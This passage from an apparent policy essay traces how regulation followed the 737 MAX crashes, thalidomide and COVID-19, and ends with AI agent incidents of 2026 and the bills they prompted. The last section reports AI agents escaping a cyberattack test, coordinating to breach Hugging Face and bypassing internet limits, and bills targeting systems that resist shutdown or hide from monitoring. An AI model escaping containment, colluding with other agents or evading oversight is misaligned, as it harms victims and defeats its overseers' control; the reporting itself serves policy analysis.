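The FAA did not ground the MAX after the first crash. Steve Dickson, who became its administrator in 2019, defended that decision at a hearing in December of that year. According to Aerospace America, he argued that the agency had believed the emergency directive was enough while Boeing worked on a permanent fix.

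The FAA's forecast covered thousands of aircraft over decades, but only about 350 MAXs were flying that winter. If every aircraft carried the same risk each year, the chance of another fatal crash in the four months after the Lion Air crash was around 1 percent. An official who trusted the model could reasonably have thought a few months' delay was tolerable, especially as grounding a popular aircraft costs airlines and passengers a great deal.

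The problem was the model's assumption about pilots. According to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), the FAA concluded that 99 crews out of 100 could follow the directive and react within ten seconds. Boeing's test pilot had failed to react that quickly in a simulator in 2012, though the FAA apparently did not know this. But the agency had other reasons for doubt, because by December 2018 investigators knew of two crews who had faced the fault in flight, and one of them had crashed. The directive had since told pilots what to look for, so later crews were better prepared, but nobody had tested whether ordinary crews could do what the FAA assumed with several misleading alarms sounding at once.

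The Ethiopian pilots did flip the switches, which cut electrical power to the stabilizer. They then had to move it with a hand-turned wheel, but they could not turn the wheel at the speed they were flying. They appear to have restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. American investigators later argued that the crew had made matters worse by leaving the engines at take-off power. Even if the investigators were right, the FAA's safety margin depended on crews making no such mistakes in their first minutes of confusion.

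Neither the FAA nor Boeing disclosed the forecast, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Clear from the beginning’*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The full figure came out at the hearing on 11 December 2019, a year after the FAA calculated it and nine months after the second crash. The public and policymakers had learned of the Lion Air crash at the same time, as with any focusing event, but only officials knew how likely another was.

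Lion Air was also an easy airline to blame. It had a poor safety record, and the European Union had banned it from its airspace from 2007 to 2016. Commentators questioned its maintenance and its pilots, although the captain and first officer had a combined total of more than 9,000 hours on 737s. Blaming the airline helped to contain the issue, in Birkland's terms. Ethiopian Airlines had a good reputation, and the aircraft that crashed had no known faults before the flight, so the airline's record no longer helped Boeing after the second crash.

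### Which countries grounded the MAX first

China's regulator ordered its airlines to stop flying the MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the Ethiopian crash, and Indonesia followed the same day. The FAA told other regulators that the aircraft was airworthy. On 12 March Singapore, Australia and Britain barred it, and the European Union's aviation safety agency suspended it across the bloc that evening. Daniel Elwell, the acting FAA administrator, said the same day that the FAA's review provided "no basis" for grounding the aircraft. Canada barred it on 13 March, and the United States grounded it a few hours later, three days after the crash.

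Canadian and American officials cited new satellite tracking data showing that the two flights had followed similar paths, and the FAA also had evidence from the wreckage. The regulators who grounded the aircraft earlier knew little more than that two new aircraft of the same type had crashed soon after take-off. They considered that enough reason to keep it on the ground until someone explained the crashes, while the FAA waited for evidence of a common cause. Waiting is defensible after ordinary accidents, since most crashes do not reveal a design fault. It is less convincing here because the FAA had already identified the design fault and forecast more crashes from it.

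Many national regulators oversee airliners, whereas American reactors and British oil platforms each had only one. Each country could close its own airspace to the 737 MAX without Washington's consent. By 13 March 2019, most of the world had barred the aircraft from landing while the FAA was still defending it. The case therefore cannot show how long the FAA would have waited to ground the aircraft had it been the only authority.

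### The Act of December 2020

The aircraft stayed grounded in the United States for twenty months. On 18 November 2020 the FAA cleared it to fly again, on conditions imposed under the agency's existing powers. MCAS now compares both sensors, normally activates only once each time the nose rises too high, and cannot overpower the pilot. Pilots must also train in a simulator, a requirement Boeing had worked to avoid.

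A day earlier the House of Representatives had taken up the *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act*, a bill to change the certification system itself. Congress included a similar measure, the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*, in a large spending bill that became law on 27 December 2020, 26 months after the Lion Air crash.

The Act kept the delegation system but tightened the FAA's control of it. The FAA must now approve the people a company chooses to represent it, and supervisors who interfere with their work face penalties. Before delegating a finding that a critical design feature complies with the rules, the FAA must review the company's assumptions about how people will behave. The Act also set up an expert review of delegation at companies that build large airliners, and provided for more oversight staff.

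Companies must disclose to the FAA any system that, without a command from the crew, can change an aircraft's flight path or control an essential function in flight. They must also explain how it works and how it can fail. MCAS fits this description almost exactly, and the provision addresses the gap that had let Boeing keep its test result to itself.

Safety assessments must use realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond when something goes wrong. After a significant design change, the manufacturer must reassess the system and submit the result, which Boeing did not do after changing MCAS in 2016.

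From 27 December 2022, the FAA could not certify a new airliner without a modern crew-alerting system, which separates urgent warnings from minor ones and helps pilots decide what to deal with first. Most newly designed airliners had carried such systems since 1982. The 737 was Boeing's only commercial line without one, because the FAA had accepted the company's argument that adding one to the MAX would be impractical and too expensive.

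As Kingdon would expect, lawmakers mostly reached for remedies that already existed. The FAA already required airlines to run safety management systems, which are formal procedures for finding and controlling hazards, under a law that Congress passed after a 2009 crash near Buffalo. The *Aircraft Certification, Safety and, Accountability Section-by-Section Summary* from Senator Cantwell's office explains that the Act extended this requirement to manufacturers, including a confidential channel for employees' reports. The response lag for manufacturers is long, though, because the FAA issued the rule in 2024 and gave existing manufacturers until May 2027 to comply.

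### The alerting deadline and the MAX 10

The crew-alerting rule affected the small MAX 7 and the large MAX 10, which Boeing had not finished certifying. Boeing said it might cancel the MAX 10 if it had to redesign the cockpit. It also argued that pilots who move between MAX models are safer with the same cockpit in all of them. Families of the victims opposed any exemption. In late December 2022, Congress lifted the deadline for aircraft whose applications predated the Act. The new law took effect two days after the deadline.

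Congress attached conditions that required Boeing to give the MAX an enhanced angle-of-attack system that can detect a false reading, and to let pilots silence false stall and overspeed warnings. These changes directly address what the two crews faced, and they apply to every MAX, including thousands that the original alerting rule would not have covered. Supporters could fairly claim that this was better for safety than putting a new alerting system in two models.

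But Congress tied the deadlines for the rest of the fleet to the FAA's certification of the MAX 10. That took far longer than Boeing had expected, which postponed the deadline for the models already carrying passengers. The FAA certified the MAX 7 in August 2026 (Werner, 2026, *Boeing's Smallest 737 Max Variant Finally Achieves FAA Certification*) and the MAX 10 on 20 October. According to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, newly certificated aircraft need the changes from October 2027, and aircraft already in service need them by October 2029. Some of the safeguards that the crashes prompted will therefore reach the last aircraft eleven years after Lion Air 610.

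Boeing (2026) announced the MAX 10's certification and called it the first airliner certified "to the full extent" of the 2020 Act. This is true only of the Act as amended, because the exemption allowed the aircraft to be certified without the alerting system that the original text required. Boeing had delivered nearly 2,500 MAXs when it made the announcement.

### The door plug and the production cap

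On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new MAX 9 as it climbed from Portland, Oregon. The panel, a door plug, fills an opening that some airlines use for an extra exit. Boeing workers had opened it at the factory so that others could repair nearby rivets, and nobody put back the four bolts that hold it in place. There was no record that anyone had opened it. The two seats beside the hole were empty, and nobody died.

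The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day and kept them on the ground for almost three weeks. It then barred Boeing from building more than 38 MAXs a month, which Reuters called unprecedented in *Boeing erwägt Produktionssteigerung bei 737 MAX*. After the crash that killed 189 people in Indonesia, the FAA had issued instructions to pilots. The two responses are not fully comparable, because inspecting bolts is simpler than rewriting flight software. Still, the near miss drew the stronger response, probably because it happened over the United States and involved a company that Congress and the FAA no longer trusted. O'Donovan's idea that policy windows open as experience accumulates fits these years better than a theory that treats each disaster in isolation.

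The near miss also showed a limit of the earlier tightening. The FAA had taken away Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, so FAA inspectors had certified the aircraft that lost its door plug as safe to fly. A final inspection could not easily reveal missing bolts behind a cabin wall. Mike Whitaker, then the FAA's administrator, told senators in 2024 that the agency had been too hands-off and had relied too much on auditing paperwork, and he sent more inspectors into the factories. In February 2024, the expert review required by the 2020 Act found a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and its other employees on safety. It also found that many employees did not understand the company's safety management system.

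The criminal case against Boeing ended without a conviction. In January 2021 the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, to avoid prosecution. The Justice Department decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms, and in 2025 the department dropped the case in return for further payments and safety spending. A jury had already acquitted the only person to stand trial, a former chief technical pilot for the 737.

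### What Boeing had regained by late 2026

The FAA has loosened its special controls on Boeing in stages. In May 2025 it renewed the company's delegated authority for three years. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again for some MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and FAA inspectors taking alternate weeks. FAA (2026) announced that Boeing could issue them for all MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026. The MAX production limit rose to 42 a month in October 2025 and to 47 in May 2026, and Boeing wants to reach 52.

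The alternating weeks worked as a rough experiment, and the FAA says that the quality findings were comparable whoever signed the certificates. The FAA's change therefore rests on better evidence than the swings in American offshore drilling rules, which are best explained by changes of president. The comparison shows that Boeing's representatives were about as good at the final check as the FAA's inspectors, but not whether that check catches the problems that matter. Boeing also knew that the agency was comparing the two. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, argues that his inspectors can now spend more time earlier in production. The door plug failure supports his case for earlier inspection, provided the FAA actually moves inspectors to that work.

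The July decision gave Boeing back the power to certify that each finished aircraft matches the approved design. *FAA Says Boeing Can Decide Whether Or Not Its Planes Are Safe* (Werner, 2026) describes this as Boeing regaining the FAA's trust to certify its own planes, which can mislead because Boeing employees had kept a part in approving the designs themselves. MCAS went wrong at that stage, and the 2020 limits still apply there. Boeing's current delegation runs until 2028, when the FAA will have to decide whether to renew it.

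## Two contrasting cases: thalidomide and COVID-19

Thalidomide, a sedative that harmed thousands of unborn children, never went on sale in the United States, yet Congress rewrote American drug law within three months of a newspaper story about it. The World Health Organization estimates that the COVID-19 pandemic led to about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The United States is still implementing its new rules on the kind of laboratory research that some people blame for the pandemic, more than six years after it began.

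### The drug that Frances Kelsey did not approve

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in 1957 as an unusually safe sleeping pill, and many women took it for nausea in pregnancy. If taken in the early weeks, it could stop a child's limbs and organs from forming properly. More than 10,000 children worldwide were born with this damage, and many died in infancy.

In September 1960, the American firm William S. Merrell applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell thalidomide. The application fell under a 1938 law that Congress had passed after a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than a hundred people. The law required manufacturers to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, but the drug could go on sale automatically if the agency raised no objection within 60 days.

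The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the FDA a month earlier. As a graduate student she had helped identify the poison in the elixir. She judged Merrell's evidence inadequate, and each time she told the company so, the 60 days began again. Early in 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal about nerve damage in patients who had taken thalidomide for a long time. She asked Merrell to show that the drug was safe in pregnancy, but it could not. The company contacted her or her superiors about fifty times to hurry the decision.

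In November 1961 a Hamburg paediatrician, Widukind Lenz, linked thalidomide to birth defects, and Grünenthal withdrew the drug. Merrell withdrew its application to sell it in the United States in March 1962. By then Merrell had given more than 2.5 million tablets to over a thousand doctors in what it called clinical trials. Nearly 20,000 Americans took them, including several hundred pregnant women. The 1938 law did not require the company to tell the FDA about these trials, or the doctors to tell patients that the drug was experimental. The FDA counted 17 affected births in the United States, some of them to women who had obtained the drug abroad.

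### How a bill about prices became a drug safety law

The bill that became the 1962 law began as an effort to lower drug prices. Senator Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat and chair of the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, began hearings on the drug industry in December 1959. He showed that some companies charged more than ten times what their ingredients cost. His bill of April 1961 would have let competitors make a patented drug after three years if they paid a royalty. It also required companies to prove that their drugs worked, because several medical experts had told him that many did not.

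The industry fought the bill, and President John F. Kennedy gave it little support. By the summer of 1962 the Senate Judiciary Committee had removed the patent provisions. In June, industry lawyers, administration officials and aides to senior senators met without inviting Kefauver and agreed on a weaker version of the rest.

On 15 July the Washington Post ran a front-page story by Morton Mintz about the FDA reviewer who had kept thalidomide off the American market. Kefauver's staff had tipped Mintz off. Within days other papers had printed photographs of children harmed by the drug, and reporters had learned that Merrell's tablets were still in American homes. An Arizona television presenter, Sherri Finkbine, had taken thalidomide that her husband brought back from Britain, and her search for a legal abortion became national news. On 1 August Kennedy asked Americans to check their medicine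 cabinets and called for a stronger law. The Senate passed one on 23 August by 78 votes to none, and Kennedy signed it on 10 October.

The Kefauver-Harris Amendments required "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug does what its maker claims. The FDA now had to approve a drug before a company could sell it, whereas previously a company could go ahead if the agency did not object. The law also gave the agency control over clinical trials and required doctors, with some exceptions, to get patients' consent. It did not restore Kefauver's patent proposals.

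Kingdon's account fits this case closely. The remedy was ready, and the policy entrepreneur even helped to create the event that got it passed. The case also shows that a remedy may fit the event only loosely. Thalidomide worked as a sedative, so requiring proof of effectiveness would not have kept it off the market. Kelsey had stopped it under the old safety rule. Only the provisions on clinical trials and automatic approval dealt with what had nearly gone wrong.

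### Did a near miss do the work of a disaster?

Harm abroad was not enough to move Congress. *Time* magazine reported on the malformed children in February 1962, and in May Helen Taussig, an American heart specialist who had investigated in Germany, described them to a House committee. In June the senators' aides weakened Kefauver's bill anyway. FDA officials had known since the winter how close the country had come to a similar disaster, but that did not move Congress either. The Mintz story gave the public a heroine, and the publicity that followed showed Americans that the danger had reached their own homes.

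This sequence does not fit neatly with Birkland's definition of a focusing event, in which officials and the public learn of the harm at about the same time. Officials knew about thalidomide months before the public did. But they had no reason to hide the story, since it made the FDA look good, and Merrell was too compromised to offer a convincing rival account.

West Germany is the best reason to doubt that the amount of harm determines the regulatory response. It had several thousand affected children, far more than any other country, but did not require companies to prove that new drugs were safe and effective until a 1976 law took effect in 1978. Britain, with several hundred surviving victims, set up a voluntary system of checks in 1963 and passed a full licensing law in 1968. Neither country had a bill like Kefauver's pending in its legislature in 1962.

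However, thalidomide was a near miss only for the United States. American newspapers could print photographs of children harmed in other countries, and the drug would hardly have made the front page if Kelsey had stopped it before anyone anywhere had taken it. The case shows that a country can tighten its rules without suffering the disaster itself, but not that it can do so without any disaster.

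The response was much faster for new drugs than for old ones. FDA rules on clinical trials took effect in February 1963. The law also covered drugs the agency had cleared since 1938, but the review of those drugs did not begin until 1966. By 1984 the FDA had examined about 3,400 products and found more than 1,000 ineffective.

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 amendments had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and cost patients more than they saved. Other economists replied that the decline had begun earlier and that Britain, without the same law, saw one too. Congress has since loosened the standard a little, for example by allowing the FDA from 1997 to accept one good trial with confirming evidence. The requirement to prove effectiveness remains, and it is one of the longest-lasting regulatory ratchets in American safety law.

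### Why COVID-19 does not fit the definition

DeLeo and colleagues checked the pandemic against each part of Birkland's definition and found that it met only two, being rare and revealing harm. Unlike an earthquake, it gave American policymakers weeks of notice, since Chinese officials reported a cluster of infections on 31 December 2019 and the virus was not spreading widely in the United States until late February. Officials also knew about it before the public did, and the harm was global instead of falling on one place or community.

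COVID-19 drew a lot of attention from Congress and the press. The researchers counted mentions of new diseases in the Congressional Record and the New York Times in each quarter from 1995 to 2020. They report that each rise of one standard deviation in COVID-19 cases, about 1.7 million, was associated with almost 70 percent more entries in the Record and over 300 percent more newspaper stories. They seem to have taken these percentages directly from the coefficients of a model on a logarithmic scale, in which case the increases it implies are larger. The data include only the first nine months of the pandemic.

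DeLeo and colleagues propose sorting crises by how fast the signs of harm build up and how long the effects last. SARS built up quickly in 2003 and ended within months, like most natural disasters. Avian influenza built up slowly for years, which gave officials time to prepare. COVID-19 built up quickly and persisted. Such a crisis can open several policy windows, but legislators use them for relief because people are still falling ill and losing their jobs. Congress's ordinary business also stopped for much of 2020, and members working from home had fewer chances to learn from each other. The researchers expected broader reform once the pandemic receded.

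Their definition leaves out blame, which seems at least as important here. Most scientists who have published on the question think the virus passed from animals to people, probably through a market in Wuhan. Others suspect an accident at a laboratory in the same city, and the CIA leaned that way in January 2025, with low confidence. China has not released the records that might settle the question. An animal origin would justify limits on the wildlife trade, and China banned the trade in wild land animals for food in February 2020, within weeks of the outbreak. A laboratory accident would justify stricter rules on research. In Birkland's account, groups that want new rules must first convince people of the cause, which no group could do after COVID-19.

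The dispute also became partisan. On 6 August 2026 the Senate Homeland Security Committee voted along party lines to hold Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease expert during the pandemic, in contempt of Congress, according to Texas Public Radio's *Senate Homeland Security committee votes to hold Fauci in contempt of Congress* (2026). He had refused to answer questions, citing his right not to incriminate himself. The committee had found it easier to agree on a remedy than on who was to blame. In 2024 it approved a bill by its leading Republican, Rand Paul, to create an independent board to review risky pathogen research. The vote was 8 to 1, according to *Historic Biosafety Law Advances with Strong Bipartisan Support!* by Biosafety Now, an advocacy group that campaigned for the bill.

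### Whether repeated crises numb the public

Another explanation for weak responses is that people have heard too many alarming stories. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* argues that the flood of information, false claims and political quarrels during COVID-19 made it harder for later disasters to hold the public's attention. The study used a year of Google searches to measure interest in each of 18 hurricanes, six before the pandemic, six during it and six after. Interest fell significantly during the pandemic and stayed lower afterwards. Unlike DeLeo and colleagues, the paper treats COVID-19 as a focusing event, and a huge one.

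The evidence is suggestive but limited, because it covers only six storms per period. Hurricanes also differ greatly in strength and in how many people live in their path, and people may have moved from Google to other sources of news. Even if the public became harder to alarm, specialised regulators may not need sustained public attention. The FAA acted within a day of the door-plug failure in January 2024, well after the supposed numbing began.

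### Rules on risky pathogen research before 2025

The rules at issue concern gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus or other microbe new abilities, such as spreading more easily. Supporters say it helps scientists anticipate pandemics and design vaccines. Critics fear that an enhanced virus could escape.

The United States began tightening its rules on risky pathogen research years before COVID-19. It adopted its first policy in 2012, after two teams altered a deadly bird flu so that it passed through the air between ferrets. In 2014 government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room. Nobody fell ill, but that October the White House paused funding for certain gain-of-function studies on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS.

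A framework adopted in 2017 ended the pause. The health department would review proposals likely to create an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and could fund them if the benefits justified the risk. It reviewed only a handful of projects in the following years, largely because the agencies that wanted to fund the work decided which proposals to send for review.

COVID-19 led to changes, but slowly. In December 2022 Congress told the White House to review the policies on risky pathogen research and barred the health department from funding such research in certain foreign countries, including China. The pandemic and American-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan spurred a new policy in May 2024, according to *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a *Science* article reposted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center. The policy would have put more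 experiments through special review, but it was narrower than a 2023 proposal.

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, ordering officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days.

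### The 2025 order and what came of it

The order directed agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research until the new policy was ready. According to PolicyRisk, it also cut off funding for risky work in countries without adequate oversight, and violators could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years.

The deadline passed in September 2025 with no policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who campaigns for tighter rules and had advised the National Institutes of Health (NIH) on the drafts, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. The government released it eight days later, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

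The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, and on paper goes further than any of them. It bans federal funding for work that could seriously harm society and that seeks, or has a substantial risk of achieving, any of seven outcomes. These include making a microbe more harmful, more transmissible or able to infect new species, and recreating an extinct one. The ban also covers "mirror" organisms, built from molecules that are mirror images of those in natural life. It applies to any biological agent, whereas earlier rules worked from lists of pathogens.

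A single independent body reviews research that might produce one of the seven outcomes and makes a recommendation to the funding agency, which still makes the decision. The body can also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists declare that their work raises no concern, so it might catch risky proposals that an agency would not have sent for review under the 2017 framework.

The policy's aim is clearer than its wording. It calls potentially dangerous research "permissible" after review, but also says that a scientist's plan for reducing the risk is not a plan for allowing such research. One passage gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance, and another gives them 120. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists'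 *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health noted in May 2025 that experts were complaining about vague wording in the order itself, so officials had more than a year to fix it.

The suspension continues until agencies issue their guidance and set up the reviews. The 120-day deadline fell on 17 November 2026, and universities have until mid-January 2027 to create their review committees. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, reports that 40 projects were stopped in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is an odd main target for a policy meant to prevent pandemics.

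The policy also binds only institutions that take federal grants. They must report privately funded work of this kind every year, while other laboratories are merely encouraged to follow the rules. According to a footnote, stopping all such research in the United States needs "additional statutory action". Paul's bill could have provided part of that, but in November 2026 the law firm Jones Day (2026) still described further legislation as something for officials to explore. Without a statute, a later president can replace the 2026 policy as easily as Trump replaced the one before it.

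Other changes deal more directly with accidents and misuse. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending the agency's laboratory safety guidelines, which date from the 1970s and cover genetic engineering, to all biohazards, while easing the rules for low-risk work. Comments closed on 19 October. From July 2027, scientists with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow a national screening policy, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a bulletin on regulatory changes.

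### An unused warning shot?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, use COVID-19 to argue that people should not count on a warning shot to make policymakers act sensibly. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that experts had worried about laboratory leaks for years before the pandemic. They take no position on its origin. They argue that even a remote chance that research had killed millions of people should have been enough to ban the most dangerous experiments, especially since few scientists do them and the benefits have been negligible. Yet in August 2025 such research continued "largely unfettered" around the world, and they thought politics might have made the problem harder to solve.

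Their argument from uncertainty is strong, because a government does not need to know what caused one pandemic to see that a laboratory could cause the next. Their view of the benefits is easier to dispute, since many virologists think that some of this work helps with vaccines and surveillance. The tuberculosis projects also show how easily a ban can reach research with little pandemic risk.

They wrote three months after the executive order, and they acknowledge in a note that the United States seemed inclined to stop paying for the research, but add that there had been little or no global coordination. The 2026 policy makes their claim that "no such reaction occurred" too sweeping for the United States, but it does not much weaken the rest of their case. The ban came more than six years after the outbreak, does not cover privately funded research, and binds no other government, although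 a virus that escaped anywhere could spread everywhere.

The timing also suggests that the pandemic did less to tighten regulation than the 2024 election. Trump's party had embraced the theory that the virus came from a laboratory, and he returned to office with critics of gain-of-function research among his health officials. One was Jay Bhattacharya, the new head of NIH, who had sat on Biosafety Now's board. In Kingdon's terms, the problem had been obvious for five years before the politics changed. By contrast, the mishaps of 2014 made nobody ill but led to a pause in funding within months.

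## The AI agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026 a group of AI agents broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, such as running code or using websites. The agents ran on models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which was testing how well they could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI meant to keep them inside a closed test environment, but they got out and reached the internet.

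The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had broken in. On 21 July, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*, OpenAI said that the agent had run on its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable unreleased model. Fox News' *AI kill switch bill could shut down rogue models* reports that the agents reached some internal datasets and several service credentials, and that Hugging Face found no sign of changes to the models it hosts for the public. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

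More disclosures followed. On 30 July Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. It disclosed a fourth case in September. Meta, Google and the Australian government also made disclosures.

The July breach was a near miss, although it had a victim. It meets most of Birkland's conditions for a potential focusing event. It was sudden and possibly the first of its kind, it showed that much greater harm was possible, and OpenAI disclosed its role a day after discovering it. Anthropic's breaches fit less well, because the public learned of them about three months after the earliest one.

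### What the companies did

OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic said that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

These measures did not prevent another incident. By OpenAI's account, on 20 September an agent in a training run bypassed the limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and, within days, paused other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

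It would be unfair to call these measures mere public relations, because shelving a flagship product is expensive. But they do not count as stricter regulation, because no law or regulator required them and OpenAI could decide for itself when its safeguards were good enough to resume.

By mid-September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were all asking for more government oversight, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). This attitude to regulation was unusual, and the closest parallel among the earlier cases is the North Sea operators' support for a single regulator after Piper Alpha.

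### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord* names the company signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

The one-page accord describes four layers of checks. Each company should monitor and control its models during training and use. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should each test whether the controls work. A board committee should then read both sets of findings and make sure that managers fix the problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the document specifically asks companies to ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways, which had happened in July.

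The accord is voluntary, and the government does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord imposes no new regulatory requirements, though some of the commitments could later become law.

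The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, so the accord looks a little like the nuclear industry's INPO. But plant operators take INPO's criticism seriously partly because a regulator can close their plants, and no agency has that power over an AI company that ignores its auditor. An executive order that Trump signed the same day requires federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a definition within 60 days.

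The government had taken firmer action before the breach. In June, with no disaster to prompt it, the Commerce Department placed export controls on two new Anthropic models because researchers at Amazon had found a way round one model's safeguards. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality and had to suspend the models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. Trump also signed an order in June that allows the government to assess the national security risks of the most advanced systems before release, according to Eastern Eye's *After a rogue AI incident, US lawmakers want the power*.

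### The AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act

Members of the House introduced two bipartisan bills on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the FRONTIER Act.

As in the earlier cases, legislators' proposals came before the event. The copy of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on Lieu's website carries a drafting date of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. Another House member introduced an *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) on 25 June.

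The comparison below covers the main provisions of the two July bills, using the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) for the second.

| | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) |
|---|---|---|
| Department in charge | Homeland Security | Commerce |
| Models covered | Those developed with more than $100 million of computing | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
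| Companies covered | Those that offer the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year | All developers of such models, with heavier duties for those that spent $1 billion on AI and earned over $50 million in three years, and heavier still at $10 billion and $5 billion |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
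| Highest penalty | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order | $1 million a day for each reporting or transparency violation |
| Incidents during tests | Excluded | Loss of control of a model counts, with no exception for tests |

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop their systems, cut off users or shut a system down completely. After a "covered incident", the Homeland Security secretary could order a company to do any of these things. An incident would count if a system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its actions from monitoring, pursued a goal that its developer did not intend, or caused at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage that nobody intended. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider and then go to court, but the request would not suspend the order.

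The definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its faults). The Hugging Face breach began in such a test, and one of the models was not on sale. Fox News concludes that the breach would probably not have triggered the bill, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the same doubt.

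The exclusion is sensible because testers need to provoke dangerous behaviour, and a company that risked a federal order each time it found some might look less hard. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents got out, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment". But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so the argument might fail. The FRONTIER Act handles the problem better, although it does not define loss of control. It exempts a model that deceives its developer during an evaluation designed to elicit deception, but has no such exemption for a model that escapes control. It also covers models that a company uses only internally.

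Libertarian critics dislike the kill switch idea altogether. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports "serious concerns" that the bill is a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident", though the bill's drafting date largely undermines that criticism. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made a stronger objection when he told the magazine that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. The July attack supports his point, since OpenAI took over a week to identify the agents as its own, and until then officials would not have known which company to give an order to. Thierer also worries that companies would treat the legal minimum as the goal, as the Kemeny Commission found that nuclear utilities had.

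The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. This kind of federal override of state law is called preemption. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, objects to the preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. The House Democratic Commission on AI, which Lieu co-chairs, had opposed the June draft within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

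### What stopped the bills

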